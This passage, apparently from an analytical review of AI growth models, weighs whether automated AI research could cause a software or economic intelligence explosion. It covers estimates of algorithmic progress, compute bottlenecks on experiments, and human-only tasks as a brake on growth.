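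A newer estimate is twice as high. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) give a central estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold a year. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. To measure how much capability rises with computing power alone, they compared models within three generations of Llama, because the models in each generation differ in size but share algorithms and data. They attributed the rest of the improvement at the frontier to better algorithms.

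Most of the uncertainty comes from the Llama comparison. The first two generations give yearly gains of fivefold and fourfold, but Llama 3.1 gives twentyfold, and Ho and colleagues don't know why. Their full range runs from no gain to 50-fold. Their central estimate rises to about ninefold when they follow the models with the best algorithms at each date instead of the most capable models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study's range of twofold to sixfold.

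Some estimates are far higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the least computing that any model from 2023 to 2025 had needed so far to reach each level of capability, and finds gains of 16-fold to 60-fold a year. A commenter on the LessWrong version objects that the result depends mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Many people believe that the developers of these models used a lot of computing to make up for inefficient algorithms, which would make the models that later matched them look like a bigger advance than they were.

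Matching an existing model can also be easier than building the first one, because developers can train a small model on a larger model's output. Ho and colleagues exclude models trained this way because such a model's training run doesn't include all the computing that went into it. The lower figures are more relevant to the 2026 growth model because its feedback loop depends on new discoveries.

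Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, said most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train and that outsiders generally overestimate the figure. The count includes post-training, according to a LessWrong thread, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

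If outsiders overestimate the computing used for recent models, they underestimate how efficient the algorithms have become. For example, if an estimate of sixfold yearly progress compares models two years apart, and the computing figure for the newer model is three times too high, the true gain is more than tenfold a year. However, McCandlish was speaking about models from 2026, so the correction may not apply to estimates based on older models.

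Kaplan also published a chart of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any post-training. Loss falls with more computing power as well as with better algorithms, so the chart alone doesn't give a rate of software progress. It also leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code.

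Nearly all of these estimates concern the efficiency of training a model. In the 2026 model, software quality means how much work AI can do on a given amount of hardware, so the efficiency of running a model matters too. Forethought cites an informal analysis estimating that the amount of text a dollar buys from language models of equal performance has doubled every 3.6 months since late 2021. That is a tenfold gain each year, but some of it came from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins.

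### How fast research effort grows

Davidson and colleagues cite growth of 140 percent a year in the headcount of AI labs. Headcount leaves out researchers' computing, the ideas they take from outside the labs and the research that AI now does, and each omission affects the estimated returns. If AI does a growing share of the work, for example, research effort is rising faster than headcount, so dividing by headcount growth makes the returns look too high.

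Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of the research group Epoch AI tried two other measures in their 2025 essay on why the debate needs experiments. One was the number of papers on language processing, which gave central estimates of r above 1, with wide ranges. This count leaves out ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, a design feature of language models that came from computer vision.

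The other measure combined staff and computing at OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Staff grew at a continuous rate of about 85 percent a year and spending on computing at about 130 percent. Ho and Whitfill gave computing two thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research costs, so effort grew at about 115 percent a year. The measure leaves out universities, where staff and computing have probably grown more slowly, so including them would lower the growth of effort and raise the estimated returns.

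Davidson and colleagues cite this essay for returns of about 1.2 to 1.8 in frontier AI. But the essay's growth rates for OpenAI and its figure of 110 percent a year for software progress together give returns of 0.96.

AI companies have better data. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing the share of the company's research that AI performs and how the company divides its computing between uses. Both would help outsiders measure effort, but competition limits what companies disclose. METR, an AI evaluation nonprofit, had extensive access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could help other developers move faster. Even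 with full access to that evidence, METR found that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

### Dividing one rate by the other

Dividing the paper's 110 percent growth rate for software by its 140 percent rate for headcount gives returns of about 0.8, but this is correct only if both are continuous rates. A continuous rate of 110 percent means threefold growth over a year, while an ordinary yearly rise of 110 percent means 2.1-fold growth.

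If the 140 percent is an ordinary yearly rise, headcount grew 2.4-fold a year, which is a continuous rate of 88 percent, and the returns are about 1.3. This reading fits better with the growth of OpenAI's staff, which was about 2.3-fold a year. Whether the 140 percent is read as a yearly or a continuous rate therefore determines which side of the threshold the estimate falls on.

The following table repeats the calculation for different rates of progress and effort. Each result is one continuous growth rate divided by another, and none comes from the studies themselves. The middle column uses Ho and Whitfill's measure of staff and computing, and the other two use the two readings of the headcount figure.

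| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Effort grows 2.4-fold a year | Effort grows 3.2-fold | Effort grows 4.1-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 3-fold | 1.3 | 0.95 | 0.8 |
| 6-fold | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 9-fold | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 |

The sixfold estimate gives returns above 1 in every column, which is the best evidence here for an explosion from software alone. But the uncertainty in that estimate is larger than the differences between the rows. With effort growing 2.4-fold, Ho and colleagues' full range, from no gain to a 50-fold gain, corresponds to returns between 0 and 4.5.

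The threefold gain is an average from 2012 to 2023, so it should be compared with the growth of research effort over those years, not with the recent growth of AI companies. If effort grew more slowly then, the returns were higher than the table suggests.

Even with perfect data, the ratio is too high if progress is slowing, as with Stockfish. If progress is speeding up, the ratio is too low, because software has not yet reached the growth rate that the current growth in effort can sustain. The 2024 study of language models found no strong evidence of a drastic change in speed, but its method could have missed a smaller one. Ho and colleagues later found that capabilities had improved almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. If better algorithms caused that acceleration, the true returns may be higher than the ratio.

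The paper's value of 1 is a reasonable round number given this evidence, although the more recent estimates of progress point to something higher.

### Gains that depend on scale

A better algorithm often saves a different proportion of computing in large training runs than in small ones, in which case no single rate of progress applies to both. The Transformer, the design behind modern language models, replaced an older kind of neural network called the LSTM in 2017 and 2018. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with the size of the training run.

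Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A technique might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 operations but four times as efficient in a run of 10^25. The benefit grows 3.6-fold as companies move from the smaller run to the larger, without anyone discovering anything new.

The International AI Safety Report puts the growth of the largest training runs at about fivefold a year. At that pace, moving from 10^20 to 10^25 operations takes about seven years, and the technique's growing benefit could add about 20 percent a year to measured software progress. If effort grows 2.4-fold a year, removing that 20 percent from a threefold yearly gain would lower the returns from 1.3 to 1.05. These figures extend Davidson's example and are not estimates of the real effect.

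If hardware stopped growing, this part of the progress would stop too. Hardware continues to grow in the 2026 model, so the gains could continue, but they would come from more computing power rather than from software research.

How much this inflates the estimates depends on how progress is measured. Comparing today's algorithms with those of ten years ago, in a training run of today's size, credits software with all the benefits of larger scale. Comparing each new algorithm with its predecessor, at the scale then in use, counts only the benefit it had when it was new. Davidson guesses that AI companies make the second kind of comparison every few months, and concludes that the inflation in their figures is small. Outside estimates that cover a decade could be more inflated. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that efficiency may improve faster at 10^25 operations than at 10^21, but they had too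 little data to test this and assumed that the rate was the same.

Forethought suggests that each increase in computing power may have opened up easy discoveries, because nobody had tried to design algorithms for that scale before. With fixed hardware, researchers would use up these discoveries, and new ideas could become harder to find much faster than the historical data imply. More frequent measurement would not solve this problem.

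Experiments could help separate these effects. Ho and Whitfill suggest testing how well algorithms developed in small training runs work in large ones, and measuring how much progress comes from better data. They also propose giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets to see how much each group discovers. They doubt these experiments would settle the question, partly because testing an algorithm at the frontier takes as much computing as training a frontier model, which few organisations can afford. The companies that can afford it may already have much of the relevant data, and Davidson calls on them to publish it.

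## Experiments, training and capability that the model leaves out

In the 2026 model, computing power only runs AI workers. Software research uses human and AI labour but no experiments, and nobody trains new AI systems or gathers data for them. Better software lets the same chips run more AI workers, but it doesn't make each worker more capable.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research and development computing in 2024 for experiments and 10 percent for final training runs.

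### Computing for experiments

Automating researchers doesn't supply the computing power they need for experiments, so a shortage of it could hold software research back. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model this by making research effort a combination of labour and computing. In the notation used here:

growth rate of S = F(labour, computing)^λ × S^(−β)

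The function F has a constant elasticity of substitution. This elasticity is the percentage by which a lab raises its ratio of computing to labour when labour becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to computing. If it is above 1, enough labour can make up for a shortage of computing. If it is below 1, adding labour only brings research effort closer to a ceiling set by the amount of computing.

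Whitfill and Wu then suppose that AI can replace human researchers completely while hardware stays fixed. Their conditions for explosive growth, rewritten in terms of the returns to research, are:

| Elasticity between labour and computing | Software alone explodes if |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | r > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | r × labour's weight in research > 1 |
| Below 1 | β < 0, so ideas get easier to find |

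If labour has a weight of one third, roughly its share of research costs at OpenAI, the condition in the middle row requires returns above 3. Whitfill and Wu consider the condition in the last row fairly implausible, because it implies that a fixed number of human researchers could already cause an explosion.

The elasticity estimate uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing became far cheaper relative to wages, but the labs increased computing per employee so much that wages still fell as a share of research costs. This implies an elasticity of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. On this estimate, labour substitutes well for computing, and software progress alone can become explosive if r is above 1.

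In their second version, researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs. The relevant input is then the number of such experiments a lab can run, which equals its research computing divided by the computing it uses to train frontier models. Training runs grew so fast that the cost of a frontier experiment rose faster than wages, even though computing became cheaper. The labs still spent a growing share of their budgets on computing, as one would expect if researchers can do little without experiments.

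The second estimate of the elasticity is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. Better algorithms don't relieve the shortage of experiments, because they increase the effective computing power for research and training in the same proportion. If the elasticity is this low, an explosion from software alone would be very unlikely.

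Neither estimate is secure. Whitfill and Wu's only figure for research computing came from a press report about OpenAI in 2024, and they assumed that every lab in every year used a third as much computing for research as for training. That assumption keeps the number of frontier experiments constant, so changes in headcount are the only evidence of how labs traded staff against experiments. The baseline estimate also drops from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculate computing prices differently. They describe the results of such checks as qualitatively similar, but in their own model an elasticity just below 1 makes a software-only explosion implausible. Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote the 2026 paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which describes their findings as inconclusive.

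### Davidson's reply

Davidson (2025) answered an earlier form of this objection in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, before Whitfill and Wu produced their estimates. Researchers at Epoch AI had pointed to an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labour and capital in US manufacturing. If that figure applied to AI research, and labour and computing mattered equally at the start, even unlimited AI labour would make software progress only about six times as fast.

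The next table shows how this ceiling changes with the elasticity. The ceilings come from Davidson, and the other two columns use the same formula. None of the figures account for the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

| Elasticity | Speed-up from 1,000 times the labour | From 1,000,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 6 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
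| 0.91 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 32 | 1,000 | none |

Davidson thinks the elasticity in AI research is most likely between 0.83 and 1. In that range, a shortage of computing makes only a moderate difference at first and becomes severe after AI labour has grown by several orders of magnitude. Estimates from manufacturing come from periods when the ratio of labour to capital changed perhaps twofold, so they are a poor guide to a millionfold change. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter or faster. And AI researchers can often learn from small experiments, stop unpromising ones early and design better ones, whereas a washing machine factory can't replace its production line with a small-scale version.

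A commenter on the essay noted that computing for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, while research labour has grown by only three or four. If the two were strong complements, labour would already be the bottleneck, and labs would spend a shrinking share of their budgets on computing. Davidson found this compelling against the simple version of the objection, but less so against the version based on frontier experiments, because their number has not grown in the same way.

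Davidson has two answers to the frontier version. The first is that researchers may be able to extrapolate from experiments that use ever smaller fractions of a lab's computing. The second is that progress in algorithms did not slow over the past decade, even though the number of frontier experiments the world can run fell because training runs grew faster than the supply of computing. The second answer would be strong evidence against an elasticity near zero, but it relies on a trend that nobody has measured well. In the discussion, Davidson was not confident that the trend held within individual labs.

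Davidson also points out that more efficient algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If software becomes twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Research effort then doubles regardless of the elasticity, and the condition for an explosion from software alone is again r > 1.

This removes the ceiling, but it also changes the estimate of r. If better algorithms have been reducing the computing that experiments need, past research effort grew faster than the labs' computing did. With the growth rates for OpenAI from the previous section, effort would have grown by about 188 percent a year instead of 115, and r would be about 0.6 instead of 0.96. This calculation, which is not Davidson's, suggests that the reduction in computing needs weakens the objection but doesn't eliminate it.

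Overall, Davidson estimated a 10 to 40 percent chance that, despite bottlenecks, effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware. Effective training compute is the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms.

### Experiments in the full model

Hardware is not fixed in the 2026 model, so growth in the rest of the economy can pay for more experiments, as in the earlier example of equipment for chip research. Suppose the elasticity is 1, computing has a weight of two thirds in software research, and the combined returns are 1. The explosion condition then becomes:

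0.33fS + 1.67 × (fY + 5fH + 0.53fA) > 1

Automating software research counts for a third as much as before, while automating anything else counts for two thirds more because it adds computing power for experiments. The table below compares this case with the paper's model and with the most pessimistic version, in which the number of frontier experiments is fixed and extra labour can't replace them. The last two rows are illustrative calculations, not findings by either group of authors.

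| Experiments in software research | Threshold with equal automation everywhere | Loop sum if AI does all software research and 5% of other work |
|---|---|---|
| None, as in the paper | 13% | 1.33 |
| Elasticity of 1 | 9% | 0.88 |
| Fixed number of frontier experiments, elasticity of 0 | 15% | 0.33 |

The 13 percent threshold rises only to 15 percent when software research contributes nothing to the feedback loops, because chip research still does. The scenario behind the six-year singularity is much more sensitive because most of its loop sum comes from software research. For growth to explode in the middle row, AI would have to do about 6 percent of the work outside software research instead of 5 percent, so a small change would restore the result. In the bottom row, it would have to do 15 percent.

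### Training and data

Computing is also used for training, which makes AI systems more capable as well as cheaper to run. Cunningham and colleagues let capability depend on algorithms, training compute and data. They apply the 2026 model's eigenvalue test to five stocks that can all grow: algorithms, training compute, data, computing for experiments and computing for running AI researchers. Halperin is an author of both papers, so the work by Cunningham and colleagues is partly an extension of the 2026 model rather than an outside critique.

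With shorter symbols than theirs, growth explodes if:

(a × b)/β + y × (t + d) + y × (e + k) × b/β > 1

| Symbol | Meaning: the percentage effect of | on |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1% more capable AI | the pace of algorithm research |
| b | 1% more efficient algorithms | AI capability |
| t | 1% more training compute | AI capability |
| d | 1% more data | AI capability |
| e | 1% more computing for experiments | the pace of algorithm research |
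| k | 1% more computing to run AI researchers | the pace of algorithm research |
| y | 1% more capable AI | output |

As before, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The term (a × b)/β represents the loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI finds better algorithms. In y × (t + d), more capable AI raises output, which pays for more training compute and data. In the remaining term, the extra output pays for experiments and AI researchers.

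As an invented example, suppose β, b and t are all 1, a is 0.5, d and e are 0.3, and k is 0.2. If making AI 1 percent more capable raises output by 0.2 percent, the three terms are 0.5, 0.26 and 0.1, which add up to 0.86, so growth doesn't explode. If it raises output by 0.4 percent, the sum is 1.22 and growth explodes, with no change in algorithm research. If the effect on output were large enough, purchases of training compute and data could cause an explosion by themselves.

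Training makes an explosion easier in two ways. It adds a feedback from output to AI that the 2026 model lacks. It also allows better software to do more than multiply the number of workers, because a more capable system may do much better research with the same computing power. A 1 percent improvement in software can therefore directly raise research effort by more than 1 percent in the newer model, but never in the 2026 model.

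The two sums aren't directly comparable because the model by Cunningham and colleagues leaves out chip research, the largest contributor to the 2026 sum. Including it would increase both terms that operate through output, because each dollar would buy more computing as chips improved.

Their condition also assumes that spending can keep the stocks of data and computing growing in line with output indefinitely, and that the effects in the table stay constant. This is most doubtful for data. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists limits on data and computing among the things that may slow software progress. Companies can pay experts or use AI to produce more material for the later stages of training, but filtering the text used at the start seems to give only a one-time gain. If suitable data runs short, d stops contributing to growth, and the effect of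 better algorithms on capability may fall too.

Training compute can impose a similar limit. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either the quality of the algorithms or training compute, whichever is smaller. With 100 units of training compute, improving the algorithms from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Further improvements have no effect unless training compute also increases. This limit would stop an explosion from software alone, though not necessarily one in which the economy also builds more chips.

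One test of how close the algorithm loop is to sustaining itself holds training compute and other outside inputs constant. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, a capability scale based on the benchmark study by Ho and colleagues. A doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If the returns to research are 1, research effort has to double for the next doubling to arrive as quickly as the last, so each point must raise research productivity by about 15 percent.

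The actual gain has been about 9 percent per point, based on a 16-point rise between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8 and a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported being four times as productive with AI. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and even that figure gives the loop only a little over half the strength it needs. But the 9 percent is an average over the whole period, and they expect the gain per point to be rising.

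### Capability that doesn't spread

In the 2026 model, a software improvement makes AI labour more plentiful in every sector at once. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capability, which helps AI improve algorithms, from broad capability, which helps it do other valuable work. The feedback loop in which AI improves algorithms needs only narrow capability, so AI could become extremely good at tasks with quick, automatic checks, such as making code run faster, without improving much at work where success is hard to measure.

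Algorithms might then improve explosively while the wider economy grows at an ordinary pace. This would weaken the 2026 model's economic loop, which depends on AI labour raising output. It would also weaken chip research if AI remains poor at the physical experiments.

The algorithm loop could also stall if AI can improve only some algorithms. Suppose two processes each use half of the computing needed to train a system. If AI cuts the computing that one of them needs to almost nothing but can't improve the other, total efficiency only doubles. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. This can't happen in the 2026 model because it has a single stock of software.

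### Cheaper workers and a wider range of tasks

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, distinguishes efficiency, the amount of research that a unit of computing produces on tasks AI can already do, from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. In standard growth models, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

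In Tadepalli's model, research tasks are complements. The elasticity of substitution between them, θ (theta), is below 1, so tasks that only people can do eventually hold back the rest. With a fixed number of people and chips, software explodes only if both of these returns are above 1:

rE = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort

rC = rate at which the human-only share shrinks / [(1−θ) × growth rate of research effort]

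These formulas use continuous yearly rates from a period of steady growth. The efficiency returns, rE, are the returns to software research from the previous section, applied mainly to the cost of running AI. The capability returns, rC, show whether AI takes over the remaining human tasks fast enough. When θ is 0.5, halving the share of tasks that only people can do quadruples the maximum research possible with unlimited AI labour. A higher θ makes this gain larger, which is why 1−θ is in the denominator.

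Neither kind of progress can replace the other. If AI only gets cheaper, research slows to the pace of the tasks that people still do. If AI only learns new tasks, the company spreads the same amount of AI labour over more of them, and ideas keep getting harder to find.

Tadepalli estimated rC from METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that AI succeeds at half the time. Since 2023, the horizon has doubled every 131 days. Tadepalli attributed 46 percent of its growth to software and the rest to computing. Judging by the lengths of METR's 96 test tasks, each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work it couldn't do before. With a θ of 0.61, the capability returns are 3.45, far above the threshold, while the efficiency returns are 1.07.

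Both estimates are very uncertain. Growth exploded in 49 percent of 200,000 simulations that varied the inputs within plausible ranges. Tadepalli warns that this figure is not a probability. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent of the simulations. That ranking assumes that METR's tasks resemble AI research and that length is what makes a task hard for AI. If some short tasks require judgement that AI lacks, a longer time horizon won't be enough to automate them.

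The largest source of uncertainty is how fast efficiency improves. Tadepalli combines estimates ranging from about 1.1-fold to 3.2-fold a year, and learning the true rate would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether software growth becomes explosive. The model also leaves out the computing power used for experiments and training, so the 49 percent estimate does not reflect the bottlenecks that Whitfill and Wu studied.

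Tadepalli's requirement on capability makes an explosion harder than it is under the 2026 model's condition for fully automated software research. But an explosion can be easier in Tadepalli's model than in the 2026 model if AI in the latter does only a fixed share of the research. With returns of 1.07, that share would have to be 93 percent for software alone to cause an explosion. In Tadepalli's model, people always keep some tasks, but growth can explode from a lower starting share as long as AI keeps taking over more of their tasks fast enough.

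### An explosion of labour

The philosopher Toby Ord gives a different reason why the 2026 model may understate the possibilities. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), he observes that the model describes an efficiency explosion or "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion, because AI workers become more numerous but no smarter. AI could also work on making itself smarter, and the best strategy presumably combines both, so Ord calls the model "something of a lower bound".

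The argument is sound once AI can do every research task as well as people, since a company that can then choose between making AI cheaper and making it smarter will do at least as well as one that can only make it cheaper. The argument can fail while AI still can't do some essential tasks. Tadepalli's results show that a model in which extra copies make up for missing abilities then overstates what cheap labour can achieve.

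Smarter AI does not make up for missing experiments either. Smarter researchers might need fewer experiments, which would raise the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing, but they would still need some. Historical estimates of that elasticity can't show how many, because human researchers did not become vastly more intelligent over the period the data cover.

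## Tasks that stay human as a brake on growth

In the main model, a shortage of people can slow growth but never stop it. The elasticity of substitution between AI and human labour, θ, is 1, so enough AI labour makes up for any loss of human labour. For example, if AI does 13 percent of the tasks in a sector and half the people leave, AI labour has to increase about 100-fold to keep effective labour the same. An economy with explosive growth eventually achieves that increase.

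Many workplaces depend on tasks that still need people. A hospital with unlimited AI to read scans but no more nurses than before can treat only so many patients. Economists call such tasks weak links, because the scarcest one limits total output. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks weak links largely explain why economists expect so much less growth from AI than AI researchers do. Davidson and colleagues also solve a version of their model with θ below 1, where human tasks are a bottleneck.

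### How the brake works

If all tasks are equally important and θ is 0.5, effective labour E follows:

1/E = f²/C + (1−f)²/L

Here f is the share of tasks that AI does, C is AI labour and L is human labour. More AI labour shrinks the first term, but even an infinite amount leaves the second unchanged. If AI does half the tasks and C equals L, the two terms are equal, so unlimited AI labour can at most double effective labour.

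Other values of θ give different exponents. For growth, what matters is how much effective labour rises when AI labour rises by 1 percent. This elasticity is η (eta), a letter that stood for a preference about saving in an earlier section and has a different meaning here:

η = 1 / [1 + ((1−f)/f)^(1/θ) × (C/L)^((1−θ)/θ)]

If θ is 1, the factor with C/L drops out and η equals f, which is why the main model's explosion condition contains the automation shares. If θ is below 1, the condition contains η instead, and η falls as AI labour grows.

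The table, calculated from the formulas above, shows this for a θ of 0.5. The first row has equal amounts of AI and human labour, and effective labour is measured relative to that row.

| AI labour per unit of human labour | η if AI does half the tasks | Effective labour if AI does half the tasks | The same with θ = 1 | Automation share that keeps η at 0.5 | Effective labour at that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
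| 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 76% | 4.3 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1.98 | 10 | 91% | 30 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 2.0 | 32 | 97% | 266 |

If the automated share of tasks stays at one half, the first tenfold increase in AI labour produces most of the gain that any increase could. If AI keeps taking over tasks, effective labour grows faster than in the main model, where the automated share is fixed. This is because the people it displaces move to the remaining human tasks, which eases the bottleneck.

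In competitive markets, η is also AI's share of a sector's spending on human and AI labour. When AI labour increases tenfold in the table, its price relative to human labour falls to a hundredth of its earlier level. Spending on AI labour therefore goes from equalling spending on human labour to a tenth of it, so AI's share drops from a half to an eleventh.

The brake has a large effect near the 13 percent threshold. Suppose an economy is exactly at the threshold, with AI and people putting equal amounts of work into each task. If AI labour then doubles relative to human labour and θ is 0.5, η falls from 0.13 to 0.07 and the loop sum falls from 1 to 0.53. AI's share of tasks then has to rise from 13 to 18 percent to bring the sum back to 1.

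### How fast AI has to take over tasks

In Corollary 4, Davidson and colleagues show that explosive growth still occurs if the share of tasks people do shrinks at least (1−θ) times as fast as AI labour grows relative to human labour. To meet this condition when θ is 0.5, the human share must fall by at least about 29 percent each time relative AI labour doubles.

The paper's calibration is based on growth rates of 110 percent a year for software and 35 percent for chips, both continuously compounded. Output growth adds a little to the total and growth in the human workforce subtracts a little, so AI labour grows by about 145 percent a year relative to human labour, which multiplies it just over fourfold each year. The next table applies Corollary 4 to that rate. It also shows the ceiling on effective labour if people always keep 5 percent of the tasks, compared with people doing every task.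 Neither column comes from the paper.

| θ | Required yearly fall in the human share | Ceiling if 5% of tasks stay human |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 64% | 72 times |
| 0.5 | 52% | 400 times |
| 0.7 | 35% | 22,000 times |
| 0.9 | 13% | 10 trillion times |

At a θ of 0.5, the human share has to roughly halve every year to keep η constant, though it can fall more slowly at first, when AI does few tasks. An economy that began at the 13 percent threshold could keep η constant if AI did 24 percent of the tasks after one year, 57 percent after three and 92 percent after six. These figures assume that AI labour keeps growing at its initial rate. In an explosion it would grow faster, so AI would have to take over tasks faster too. AI labour is already growing faster than the initial rate assumed here if one counts spending on hardware, since the world's AI computing power has been doubling every seven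 months. At that pace the human share would have to fall by about two thirds a year.

The pace of automation in Corollary 4 is sufficient for a singularity, but with the paper's returns to research, a much slower pace would also be enough. If the human share shrinks by s percent whenever AI labour grows by 1 percent, effective labour eventually grows by s/(1−θ) percent, up to a maximum of 1 percent. At the corollary's pace, s/(1−θ) is 1, as though AI did everything, and the loop sum is 7.53. The sum stays above 1 if s/(1−θ) is just over 0.13. For a θ of 0.5, the human share then has to fall by about 9 percent in the first year instead of 52 percent. This is another calculation from the model's equations, and it assumes that automation speeds up along with AI labour in all four sectors, so a steady 9 percent a year would not be enough for a singularity.

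Whichever pace applies, people have no tasks left at the date of the singularity. If AI can never do some essential tasks, there is no singularity for any θ below 1, because effective labour cannot rise above a ceiling. Growth then falls back towards the rate that population growth and rising human productivity can sustain. But the ceilings in the table are high. With a θ of 0.5 and 5 percent of tasks left to people, effective labour could still grow several-hundredfold before reaching the ceiling, and with a θ of 0.9 the ceiling would hardly matter in practice.

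### Estimates of the elasticity between tasks

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reviewed the debate in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* and complained that many arguments against explosive growth lacked numbers. They defined explosive growth as growth above 30 percent a year, which need not be hyperbolic. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

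Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, have since quantified the bottleneck argument, setting the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3. Nobody has measured this elasticity directly for AI, so they infer it from research on how easily firms substitute capital for labour. One survey of that research reports an average of 0.3, and newer studies find 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these estimates as upper bounds because firms can also automate whole tasks when labour becomes expensive, which makes substitution look easier than it is between a fixed set of tasks.

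Their other evidence is the share of US business income that goes to the owners of computers and other information technology. It rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0 percent, even though computing power has grown enormously. If computers substituted easily for other inputs, firms would have bought so much more computing as it got cheaper that the share would have grown. One would expect this fall if θ is below 1, for the same reason that AI's share of spending falls in the first table. But it doesn't give a precise value for θ, because firms were also finding new uses for computers, which pushed the share up.

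Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) use an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, written for the Anthropic Institute. That value comes from an estimate of substitution between three broad groups of occupations. They note that other estimates based on occupations are above 1, and if those were right for tasks, there would be no brake. But occupations are bundles of tasks, and an economy may be able to manage with fewer lawyers and more accountants even if it can't skip any step in a legal case. Values between 0.3 and 0.5 seem more plausible for the economy as a whole than the main model's 1.

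The value may differ between sectors. Software research may offer more ways to work around a missing input than nursing does. Tadepalli's estimate for research tasks, from the previous section, was 0.61. Davidson's warning about applying manufacturing estimates to AI research also applies to these historical estimates.

### Infinite output from some of the tasks

Jones and Tonetti show how strong the brake is by supposing that machines become infinitely productive at some tasks while everything else stays the same. If those tasks account for a share s of GDP, output is multiplied by:

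[1/(1−s)]^(θ/(1−θ))

Software accounts for about 2 percent of US GDP. They assume that cognitive tasks, meaning anything a remote worker could do at a computer, account for a third of GDP. The last column of the table relaxes one of their assumptions and is not their result.

| θ | Gain from infinite software | Gain from infinite cognitive work | The same if displaced workers move to other tasks |
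|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 18% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% | 368% |
| 1 | infinite | infinite | infinite |

The 18 percent gain from infinitely productive cognitive work is surprisingly small, partly because the calculation leaves the displaced workers idle. In the example, cognitive workers earn half of all labour income, so moving them to the remaining human tasks would double the labour available there. If they were as productive as the people already doing those tasks, output would rise by 48 percent even with no new machines. This would still be a one-time gain, not explosive growth, but it shows that how much the remaining human tasks limit growth depends on how the economy reorganises as well as on θ.

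Jones (2026), in *AI and Our Economic Future* (*Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Summer 2026), illustrates the argument with the history of computing. People now have about 100 million times more transistors on their desktop computers than people had in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times more productive. Computers can invert matrices extremely fast, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert. The journal's managing editor also looks back at computing in *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a post on the blog Conversable Economist. A forecaster in 1970 who knew how far the price of computing would fall could easily have predicted that most workers would become obsolete, yet US growth carried on at about 2 percent.

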